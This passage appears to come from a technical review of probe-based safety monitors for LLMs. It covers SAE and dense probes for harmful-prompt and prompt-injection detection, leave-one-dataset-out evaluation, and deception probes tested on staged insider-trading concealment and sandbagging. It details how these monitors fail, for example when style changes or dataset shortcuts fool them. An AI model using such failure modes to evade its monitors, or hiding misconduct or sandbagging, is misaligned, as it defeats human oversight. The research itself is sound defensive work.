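Researchers don't always need an SAE to find such flaws. Counting final punctuation marks would have exposed the one in AdvBench, and a dense probe can reveal the same pattern as a latent, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed for the full stops in AI-written texts. But researchers only count punctuation if they already think it might matter, and a ranked list of latents can reveal patterns that nobody had thought to check. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the missing questions with dense probes alone. They also point out that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the monitored model, since the flaw is in the data.

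### The argument for a sparse selection

Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to transfer better because a probe with only a few inputs has less room for accidental patterns. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Harmful intent is a simple function of a few concepts that the model represents, such as danger or violence.
2. The SAE has a latent, or a small group of latents, for each of those concepts.
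3. Selection on the source dataset picks those latents and not ones that track accidental patterns.
4. The chosen latents respond to the same concepts in new prompts.

Aaronson and colleagues proved a formal version in 2026. Let $f$ be the true rule for the labels and $h$ the learned one, each depending on at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $A$ be the set of features that either rule uses, so $A$ has at most $2k$ members. Suppose $h$ makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples, with

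$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the rules are once the $k$ features are fixed (for a linear probe, $d = k+1$). Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples from any target dataset in which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in the source. All the other features can change in any way. The reason is simple. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an example depends only on the features in $A$, so if those are distributed as before, so are the mistakes.

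A second version requires only partial overlap between the distributions, at the cost of more training examples.

The term $k\log n$ accounts for having to search for the right features. For 20 latents out of 131,072, $d + k\log n$ is 21 + 236 = 257. For a dense probe on Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions, the corresponding number is 3,585. By this measure the sparse probe needs far fewer examples, although the constants in the proof would cancel much of its advantage.

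Aaronson and colleagues also give an example in which sparsity seems to help. They trained L1-penalised classifiers on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested them in Texas. Balanced accuracy in Texas was 81.7% with eight features, peaked at 86.8% with about 100, and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on held-out Californians barely changed between about 100 and 700 features. The 86.8% is a ceiling, because finding the best number of features for Texas requires Texan labels. Choosing the number by Californian validation score gave about 450 features and 86.2% in Texas.

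### Which premise fails for harmful intent

A probe with 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but failed on unfamiliar ones. The theorem implies that, if there were enough training examples, either the true rule doesn't depend on so few latents or the distribution of the relevant latents changed.

The distribution almost certainly changed, because the test used new jailbreaks. If a probe relies on a latent that responds to the style of the training jailbreaks, that latent belongs to $A$, and the theorem offers no guarantee once the style is different. The latent for question marks has the same weakness. The rule "no question mark means harmful" uses only one feature, so it is as sparse as possible, but it fails when harmful requests are phrased as questions. Limiting the number of latents limits how many accidental patterns a probe can use, but does not favor the right latents.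 Smith and colleagues list this among their possible explanations.

They also suggest that the SAE may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them poorly. The loss on reconstructions supports this, since it appears before anyone selects a latent.

Alternatively, harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts, perhaps because it depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels. Llorente-Saguer's results give some reason to doubt that it corresponds to a single feature. In four instruction-tuned models, a direction fitted to each dimension's maximum over the prompt and a direction fitted to the last token both separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even though they were about 73° apart.

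A concept can also be simple without being sparse, because a single direction can combine many dimensions. The dense probe's weighted sum is one such direction. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features. Harmful intent could therefore be a single direction in the activations and still take dozens of latents to describe.

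This makes the dense probe's success possible but doesn't predict it. For a 5% error rate, the theorem would require more than 3,585 / 0.05, or about 72,000, training examples even before the constants, but Smith and colleagues had only 4,046. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a linear probe can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A known type of request inside a new jailbreak is such a combination.

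### Does the experiment test sparse autoencoders?

Marks objected that experiments like this test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to transfer much better than dense ones. In his view, a negative result would be evidence against a use of interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular.

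Marks was responding to Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, who had argued that a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a result slightly below the dense probe's, but that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't one of them. He added that this experiment was only one of several reasons the team changed direction.

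Marks's objection is sound for the probes on selected latents, because they could fail if any of the four premises were false, and only one premise concerns the quality of the SAE. The objection has less force against the reconstruction test, which doesn't require the probe to be sparse.

In the discussion that Marks joined, another commenter suggested that the model might represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it. An SAE that accurately captured the model's representation would then do worse than a dense probe trained to match the benchmark. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of the SAE, but someone who needs to detect harmful requests cares about the benchmark's definition.

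### Two classifiers that favoured latents

Bricken and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs, in a note they asked readers to treat as preliminary. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using an L1 penalty for the one on latents and an L2 penalty for the one on raw activations. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations 0.90. On prompts written by people, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better.

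The latents did better than raw activations on every synthetic dataset only when the researchers took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. Training the SAE on extra biology text also helped. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from taking the maximum, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's turn.

The result on translated prompts contrasts with the result for the "living room" latent, which didn't activate on French. The two studies used different models and concepts. The bioweapons classifier could also use the whole dictionary, so it could combine many latents that each responded to some of the languages.

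*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own product, which is in use. Goodfire built probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. It had to train the probes on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data, but the probes had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

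Goodfire reports that probes on SAE latents from Llama 3.1 8B kept more of their performance on real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes, which learn how to combine information from several tokens. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire says Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

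Goodfire has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test on Rakuten's customer messages. The two main probes also differed in both features and classifier, with a random forest on SAE features and XGBoost on raw activations. Goodfire says it chose the best classifier for each and also reports a random forest on raw activations, but it doesn't say which data it used to choose them. If it used the real messages, the scores on them are somewhat too high for both methods.

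Goodfire suggests several reasons why its findings differ from those of Smith and colleagues. Its shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts they tested, its probes label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of its text is Japanese. The SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution. Goodfire's SAE was also relatively small, with eight latents per dimension compared with 32 in most earlier studies, which may have reduced feature splitting.

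Another difference is that the classifier could use all 32,768 latents. Goodfire's result therefore supports using SAE latents as probe inputs, but it doesn't show that a small set of latents selected on the synthetic messages would have stayed informative on the real ones.

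## Malicious-prompt classifiers tested on a dataset left out of training

Benchmarks for malicious prompts often pool many datasets, each with its own quirks, like the question marks that separated Alpaca from HarmBench. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets and trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912.

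Malicious prompts here include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets such as a password, and prompt injections, which try to replace a model's instructions with the attacker's. An indirect injection hides the attacker's instructions in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or the output of a software tool.

### How pooled datasets give away the label

Suppose dataset A has 1,000 malicious emails that all begin with "Subject:", and dataset B has 1,000 harmless questions that never do. A researcher pools them, splits the pool at random and compares two features. One is active on texts that begin with "Subject:". The other responds to attempts to override a model's instructions, and is active on 90% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless questions. On the test half, the first feature has an AUROC of 1.00 and the second has

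$$0.5 + \frac{0.90-0.10}{2} = 0.90$$

so a selection rule that ranks by separation picks the first. On a third dataset of emails, half of them malicious, the first feature is active on every text and its AUROC is 0.50. The second still scores 0.90 if it behaves as before.

The random split can't expose this mistake, because any feature that identifies A predicts the label in both halves.

Most of Fomin's datasets have this problem.

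| Classes | Datasets |
|---|---|
| All malicious | AdvBench, HarmBench, InjecAgent, LLMail, Mosscap, Yanismiraoui |
| All benign | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge |
| Mixed (share malicious) | BIPIA (95%), WildJailbreak (90%), Jayavibhav (50%), Qualifire (40%), Deepset (37%), SafeGuard (30%) |

There are 17 names because Fomin merged the small Gandalf dataset into Mosscap. Both consist of attempts to extract a password, and the same system prompt precedes all 10,114 attacks. A probe that detects this system prompt can classify them as attacks without using any information about the attack itself.

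The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) uses probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Exams set different topics at different levels, so a probe can use the topic as a proxy for proficiency. The study therefore also tests on corpora withheld from training. For malicious prompts, *False Sense of Security* (2025) had already warned that near-perfect scores on familiar datasets may be too optimistic.

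### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses each dataset as the target once, with all the others as the source. The design comes from research on domain generalisation, which tests classifiers under conditions absent from training, such as handwritten digits rotated by a new angle. A strict version has six steps.

1. Set one dataset aside, and remove any copies of its prompts from the others.
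2. Among the remaining datasets, leave out each one in turn. For every candidate setting (a layer, a token position, a number of features, a penalty), select the features and train the probe without that dataset, then score it there.
3. Take the setting with the best average inner score. Use the inner predictions to fix the threshold, for example at the score that only 1% of benign prompts exceed.
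4. With that setting, compute the scaling, select the features and train the probe afresh on all the remaining datasets.
5. Score this probe once on the dataset from step 1.
6. Repeat for the other datasets and report each score separately.

This is nested cross-validation with whole datasets as folds. For 17 datasets and 20 settings it takes 2,737 fits, since a probe trained without datasets 3 and 8 can be used as an inner probe when either one is held out. It also requires several datasets of each class, because with only A and B, leaving out either would leave a single class to train on.

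*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing settings. The first is the inner loop above, which assumes that the new dataset resembles another draw from the same population of datasets. The second pools validation examples from all the source datasets and assumes that the new dataset is similar to them. The third chooses by accuracy on the new dataset itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle and do not accept as a valid benchmark. The choice can decide the result, since according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from specialised methods on one image benchmark disappeared without access to the test data.

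Fomin's procedure is less strict than the six steps. The probe never trains on the left-out dataset, but Fomin used overall left-out accuracy to choose the layer and token position at which to compare models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) finds that such leakage shrinks when one setting has to suit several test domains, and here it had to suit 17. But larger datasets count for more in overall accuracy. On Llama, moving from layer 19 to layer 31 raises accuracy on BIPIA from 7.4% to 63.1%. BIPIA supplies 15,000 of the 105,034 prompts, so this gain accounts for about 8 of the 10 points by which overall accuracy rises, and it would largely determine a choice between the two layers based on overall accuracy.

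For Llama, Fomin used the final layer by default, although layer 27 did slightly better (82.3% against 81.8%), so this leak had little effect on the main result. For the other models, the leak would make the scores on left-out datasets too high and their gap from the cross-validation scores too small.

Duplicate prompts also cause leakage. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, and all of these prompts were benign. When a dataset is left out, copies of its prompts stay in the training data unless the researcher removes them, although the paper suggests that leaving out the dataset eliminates this leakage.

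### Scoring a dataset that has only one class

AUROC compares malicious examples with benign ones, so it can't be computed on a dataset with only one class. For such datasets, Fomin reports accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. This accuracy equals recall (the share of attacks that the probe flags) if all the examples are malicious, and one minus the false-alarm rate if they are all benign.

Accuracy on malicious or benign prompts alone means little, because a probe that flags everything scores 100% on every malicious dataset and 0% on every benign one. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports a follow-up with 29 datasets, 22 of which have only one class. Its linear probe caught 100% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of tools. But it also flagged 99.6% of APIGen-MT and 92.7% of xLAM, two benign datasets of tool use. The probe seems to have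 treated the format of tool calls as a sign of an attack.

The threshold has to stay fixed as well. David and colleagues argue that tuning it on each left-out dataset would test the probe together with a calibrator that the user of a new dataset wouldn't have. Fomin's best thresholds, chosen using the left-out predictions, range from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. We can learn little about the probe from the low value for BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious and flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.976.

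Researchers can avoid thresholds by pooling the predictions from all the left-out datasets and computing one AUROC, but each dataset's predictions then come from a differently trained probe. Suppose one probe scores the malicious prompts in its left-out dataset at 0.9 and the benign ones at 0.6, while another probe scores those in its own at 0.4 and 0.1. Each has a perfect AUROC on its own dataset. With datasets of equal size and balance, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the second probe's malicious prompts score below the first probe's benign ones. In the follow-up, a small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 across the seven mixed datasets but a pooled AUROC of 0.747.

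Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 is pooled across datasets. Judging by the dataset sizes, only about 2% of the malicious–benign pairs behind it come from the same dataset. The rest compare prompts from different datasets, such as a password attack and an ordinary question from Dolly. Within single datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

A better test of a single-class dataset would also leave out a dataset of the opposite class with a similar format. For example, it could leave out LLMail's malicious emails and Enron's ordinary emails together. One probe could then score both datasets, which gives a proper AUROC.

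### How far the scores fell

The gap appeared in all four models that Fomin tested in full.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Left-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six datasets have official test sets, which make it possible to compare a probe's accuracy on new examples from its training datasets with its accuracy on a dataset left out of training. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy in per cent.

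| Dataset | Other examples from it in training | Left out entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 |

Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on the mixed datasets other than BIPIA. (With BIPIA included, the paper gives 41.1 points, but given the left-out accuracies in its main results, the gap could not exceed about 26 even if cross-validation were perfect.)

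The drop can have causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out Mosscap removes the system prompt as a clue, but it also removes nearly every example of password extraction. A probe could do worse because its training data contained almost no attacks of that kind. The criteria for labeling a prompt malicious may also differ between datasets.

Fomin tested the effect of related datasets by leaving out whole categories. The probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each was left out of training separately, but 44.6% when both were left out together. The score on a left-out dataset therefore depends heavily on whether a similar dataset remains in training. Someone deploying a monitor would need to know whether the training data includes a dataset similar to the new prompts.

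On Llama, a probe on all the SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.838 on the left-out dataset, compared with 0.912 for the dense probe. On Gemma, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the dense probe. Neither SAE probe used a short list of selected latents.

### Comparison with guard models

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three existing detectors. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier from Meta for injections and jailbreaks, LlamaGuard 3 is a larger one for unsafe content, and the third is Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether an input is safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-alarm rate on the five all-benign datasets. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected.

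| Detector | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Tool-use attacks | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | – | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | – | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
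| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

The probe did much better than LlamaGuard and the judge on indirect injections, but worse on harmful requests. The paper's introduction says the probe also beat PromptGuard on indirect injections at matched false-alarm rates, but the figures at those rates show the reverse (20.5% against 37.3%).

The result for tool-use attacks rests on InjecAgent alone, and the benchmark contains no benign tool use as a control, so a probe that flagged every tool call would score very well. The later false alarms on APIGen-MT and xLAM make that behavior a serious possibility. PromptGuard's perfect score on password extraction has a similar weakness, because the same system prompt appears in every attack and in no benign dataset.

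The judge's score depends on its prompt. Across four prompts, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with false-alarm rates from 0.5% to 18.9%. With the best usable prompt, which included three worked examples, it detected 46.0% with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The probe detected 68.2% at about the same false-alarm rate, so the choice of prompt explains only part of the probe's lead over the judge.

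Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* acknowledges that the probe raises too many false alarms to work as a standalone detector.

### Measuring shortcuts

To test how easily a probe could distinguish datasets, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE latents from layer 27 and 86.4% using the raw activations at the same layer. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The SAE computes its latents from the raw activations, so the latents can't add information about the dataset, but they make the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

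Recognisable datasets create an opportunity for shortcuts, but they don't prove that a probe uses them. Fomin therefore looked at how the weights of individual latents depend on the datasets in training. If $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ with all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a latent's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when the Jayavibhav dataset is left out of training, its retention is at most 0.03. Fomin reports a latent that kept 3% of its weight when that dataset was left out. A negative retention means that leaving out at least one dataset reverses the sign of the latent's weight.

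Fomin took the 50 latents with the largest weights and labeled each one a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. A second measure, the firing ratio, is the share of malicious prompts on which a latent is active divided by the same share for benign prompts.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

The eight shortcuts on the left separate the classes poorly and mostly indicate which dataset a prompt came from. The six on the right are much more active on malicious prompts, but their weight depends on one particular dataset. Checking only class separation would miss these six, because they look like good attack detectors.

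Both counts depend on the cut-offs. Shortcuts make up 28% of the 50 latents at a retention cut-off of 0.5, 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eleven latents look like good detectors at a firing-ratio cut-off of 1.0, but only one does at 2.0.

A latent can also have low retention even if it tracks the attack itself. When the training data change, the classifier can shift weight between near-copies such as P and Q. Taking the minimum over 18 removals also makes a large drop more likely. Removing random groups of prompts, matched in size to the datasets, would show how much weight a latent loses when no particular dataset is removed.

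Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts and retrained the probe. The average AUROC on the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866, perhaps because other latents carry the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

### Removing dataset identity

If dataset identity misleads the probe, removing it from the activations might help. Fomin took the weights of a 17-way dataset classifier on the raw activations and found the 16 directions that span most of their variation. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, each perpendicular to the others and of length 1, the cleaned activation is

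$$x' = x - VV^\top x$$

Overall accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions instead changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The effect varied between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. LLMail is nearly ten times as large as InjecAgent, so its gain adds about 2.0 points to the overall accuracy, while InjecAgent's loss subtracts 0.3. The other 15 datasets must therefore have lost almost 4 points on average.

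The removed directions contained part of what the probe uses to detect attacks. If $w$ is the weight vector of the malicious-prompt probe, the share of its squared length inside the removed subspace is

$$\frac{\lVert V^\top w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Fomin found 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for random subspaces. The second figure is what geometry predicts, since 16 of 4,096 dimensions is 0.39%.

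Some overlap would exist even if the probe used no shortcut. Eleven of the 17 datasets have a single class, so knowing that a prompt is malicious rules out five datasets, and knowing that it is benign rules out six. A dataset classifier will therefore use any real signal of maliciousness, and deleting the classifier's directions removes some of that signal. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) makes the general point that a probe trained for one concept also puts weight on features correlated with it, even in a set-up designed to favour the concept alone. The 9.2% therefore shows that the two signals are entangled in this benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much of the probe's signal is spurious.

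The large changes on LLMail and InjecAgent are also ambiguous. Both datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them rises whenever the probe's scores shift upwards, even if the probe is no better at ranking attacks above benign prompts. The dataset classifier also covered all 17 datasets, so the left-out dataset influenced which directions Fomin removed.

Five other remedies tested on Llama, including several ways of reweighting the training data and training against a dataset classifier, changed overall accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. Better methods may exist, but adding benign tool calls and benign emails in the same format as the attacks to the training data would address the cause directly, because the format would no longer distinguish attacks from benign text.

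### Selecting features for stability

A researcher could use retention to select features for a small probe, choosing those that keep most of their weight whichever dataset is left out of training. This is sensible, but information about the left-out dataset leaks into the selection if that dataset is used to decide which features are stable.

Suppose there are three datasets of equal size with balanced classes. The selection rule picks the feature with the largest mean difference among those with a retention of at least 0.5, where retention is calculated from the mean difference instead of the weight. Feature E separates the classes by 0.8 standard deviations in all three datasets. Feature F separates them by 1.2 standard deviations in the first two, but by 1.2 in the wrong direction in the third, which is the target.

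| | Difference with all three | Retention with all three | Difference with the first two | Retention with the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| F | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |

With all three datasets, the rule rejects F and picks E, which has an AUROC of 0.71 on the target. If the rule uses only the two source datasets, it picks F, which looks perfectly stable and stronger than E there but reverses on the target, where its AUROC is 0.20. Using the target dataset to select features is a leak that hides this failure, even if the researcher trains the probe's weights on the source datasets alone.

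A selection without leakage would recompute retention for each target, using a full probe trained on all the source datasets and other probes that each leave out one source. It may still pick F, because stability across two datasets is weak evidence about a third. More source datasets help if they differ in format and collection method, but ten datasets from the same template would add little.

Fomin's retention scores use weights from a probe trained on all the datasets. This is reasonable for their main purpose, explaining individual alarms by giving less weight to unstable latents, but it makes them unsuitable for measuring transfer. On Gemma, setting the 22 identified shortcuts to zero raised left-out accuracy by 0.7 points, more than any other remedy, but those shortcuts were identified using all the left-out datasets.

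## Deception probes and the choice of activation directions

Researchers build deception probes to detect when a model is misleading people, even if its answer looks innocent. They rarely have examples of the deception that worries them most, so they train on staged lies and hope that the probe will generalize. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a probe generalizes better when it can use only some directions in the activations. It did much better when they used labels from the target dataset to choose the directions. Without those labels, their best method recovered 78% of the improvement on one target dataset and 25% on another.

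Yoo and Skapars's source dataset consists of role-play scenarios in which the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a reason to lie. GPT-4o labelled the answers. After dropping the ambiguous cases, they had 59 honest and 172 deceptive answers. They tested the probe on three other datasets.

| Target | Situation | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | The model, acting as a trader, decides whether to report that it used inside information | 194 | 61 |
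| Insider Trading Confirm | Having hidden this, the model has to say whether it used any | 38 | 84 |
| Sandbagging | The model has instructions to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others | 375 | 246 |

The probe's input was the layer-15 activation averaged over the answer. Yoo and Skapars chose that layer because it had the best cross-domain scores in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The choice therefore depends on earlier transfer results, but it affects all the probes they compared.

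### Principal components as features

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. The next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Finding these directions takes no labels. If $v_j$ is component $j$, the projection $v_j^\top x$ is a feature like any other, and a probe restricted to a set $S$ of components computes

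$$s(x) = b + \sum_{j\in S}\theta_j\, v_j^\top x$$

Choosing $S$ is therefore a form of feature selection. The probe still uses all 4,096 dimensions, since each component combines them, but differences between activations along components outside $S$ don't affect its output. If a component mostly varies with the wording of the role-play scenarios, dropping it keeps the probe from using that component as a shortcut.

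Yoo and Skapars kept the 100 source components with the most variance. Probes trained on each target using only those components had AUROCs of 0.936 on Report, 0.950 on Confirm and 0.869 on Sandbagging. A probe trained on the source with all the dimensions scored 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the same targets. The 100 components therefore held the information needed for every target, but the weights learned on the source transferred poorly.

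### Searching with the target's labels

To find out whether source-trained weights could ever do better, Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search for each target.

1. Start with an empty set of components.
2. Add each of the 100 components in turn, train a probe on the source examples, and score it on four fifths of the target examples.
3. Keep the component that raises the AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no component adds more than 0.001, then test the final probe on the remaining fifth.

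The weights depend only on the source labels, and the target labels determine only which components are used. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder targets.

| Probe | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, greedy components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
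| Target-trained, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On Confirm, the greedy search did no better than taking the same number of components with the most variance.

These results show that some small set of source components, with weights learned from role-play lies, separates honest from deceptive answers on each target. Noise can't explain the scores, because the final test used target examples that played no part in the search. But they don't show that anyone could find the set without target labels. The greedy score is a target-selected ceiling, and Yoo and Skapars call it an upper bound for this reason. (Strictly, a better set could exist, because a greedy search doesn't try every combination.)

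The transferable subspace also differs from target to target. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on the full target datasets, it returned lists of 13, 7 and 15 components, with no component in all three. Comparing the lists in pairs gives five shared components in total, while random lists of the same lengths would give about four.

The search might even succeed if role-play lies had nothing in common with the target. Suppose 20 independent components each separate honest from deceptive answers on the target by 0.36 standard deviations. A target-trained probe that combines them has an AUROC of

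$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.36\sqrt{20}}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.87$$

Now suppose that the source data contain no information about these differences, so a source-trained probe gives the components weights of equal size and random sign. About ten signs will be right by luck. The probe with all 20 components scores 0.50, because the right and wrong signs cancel. A search that keeps only the ten lucky components reaches

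$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.36\sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.79$$

The held-out target examples don't reveal the problem, because those ten signs are right for the target. To rule this out, a researcher could shuffle the source labels and repeat the search. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that finding such a subspace is perhaps unsurprising with linear methods.

One of their comparisons suggests that the signs of the weights matter. They ranked the components by their weight in a target-trained probe, kept the top ones and relearned the weights on the source. The resulting probe did well on Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging. The components that best separate sandbagging from honest answers must therefore have included some whose source-trained weights had the wrong sign for Sandbagging.

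### Selecting without the target's labels

Yoo and Skapars tried three selection rules that use only source data. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse than the greedy search on Report and Sandbagging. Choosing those with the largest weights in the source-trained probe did about as well as using all the dimensions. Both rules took the number of components from the greedy search, so they still used a little information from the target.

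The third rule used a language model as a judge. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6 in each of two runs and trained a probe on them.

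The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on Report and from 0.606 to 0.662 on Sandbagging. The 19 components also outperformed the 19 with the most variance and the 81 that the judge left out. On Confirm, most methods did about equally well. With 621 examples, each Sandbagging score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the Sandbagging gain is small but probably real.

This result is more encouraging than that of Kantamneni and colleagues, who pruned SAE latents by their descriptions and found no average gain. It is also a cleaner test of transfer, because this judge knew the concept was deception but not which test datasets would follow. But it covers only one source dataset, one model and one list of components. Yoo and Skapars also didn't compare the list with 19 randomly drawn components, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the judge's ratings.

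The ratings are hard to explain. The judge described component 4 as a contrast between denying and admitting something, and gave it a 6. It described component 7 in nearly the same terms but gave it a 3, because the contrast seemed to depend on an explicit "No". The description of component 4 also mentions surface cues of this kind.

### Style and system prompts

Stress tests give better evidence of what a probe has picked up than descriptions do, because they change one property of the data and measure the effect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on factual questions that Gemma 3 models had answered under system prompts that asked for either honest or false answers. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new questions.

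In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes detected these examples about as well as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively in the 27-billion-parameter model. The probes seem to have learned which system prompt the model was given rather than whether its answer was false.

Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. For the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. With four of the styles added to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983, but the two averages come from different layers. The table separates the effect of the layer from that of the added styles, using only the four styles left out of training.

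| Training data | Layer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, training on more varied data raised the score by 0.062. Most of the recovery came from changing the layer, but Kumar reselected the layer as part of the augmented training, so the varied data may have helped to identify it. In the 4-billion-parameter model, varied training raised the score by a similar amount, from 0.916 to 0.979.

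The new examples varied in style but still came from honest and deceptive system prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Kumar considers this the more likely explanation for the improved scores.

### Role-play without intent to deceive

A model playing a flat-earther will give false answers that aren't meant to deceive anyone. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, call such an answer a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant. They argue that a false answer can harm a user whatever the reason for it. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, pairing a true answer from the ordinary assistant to each question with a false one from a persona such as an astrologer or a medieval physician.

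With these answers alone, a probe could succeed by distinguishing the persona's system prompt from the assistant's. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. In another test, the system prompt requires square brackets, and the model's answer to 7 + 6 is either "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, or "[11]", which is obedient but incorrect. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

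| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
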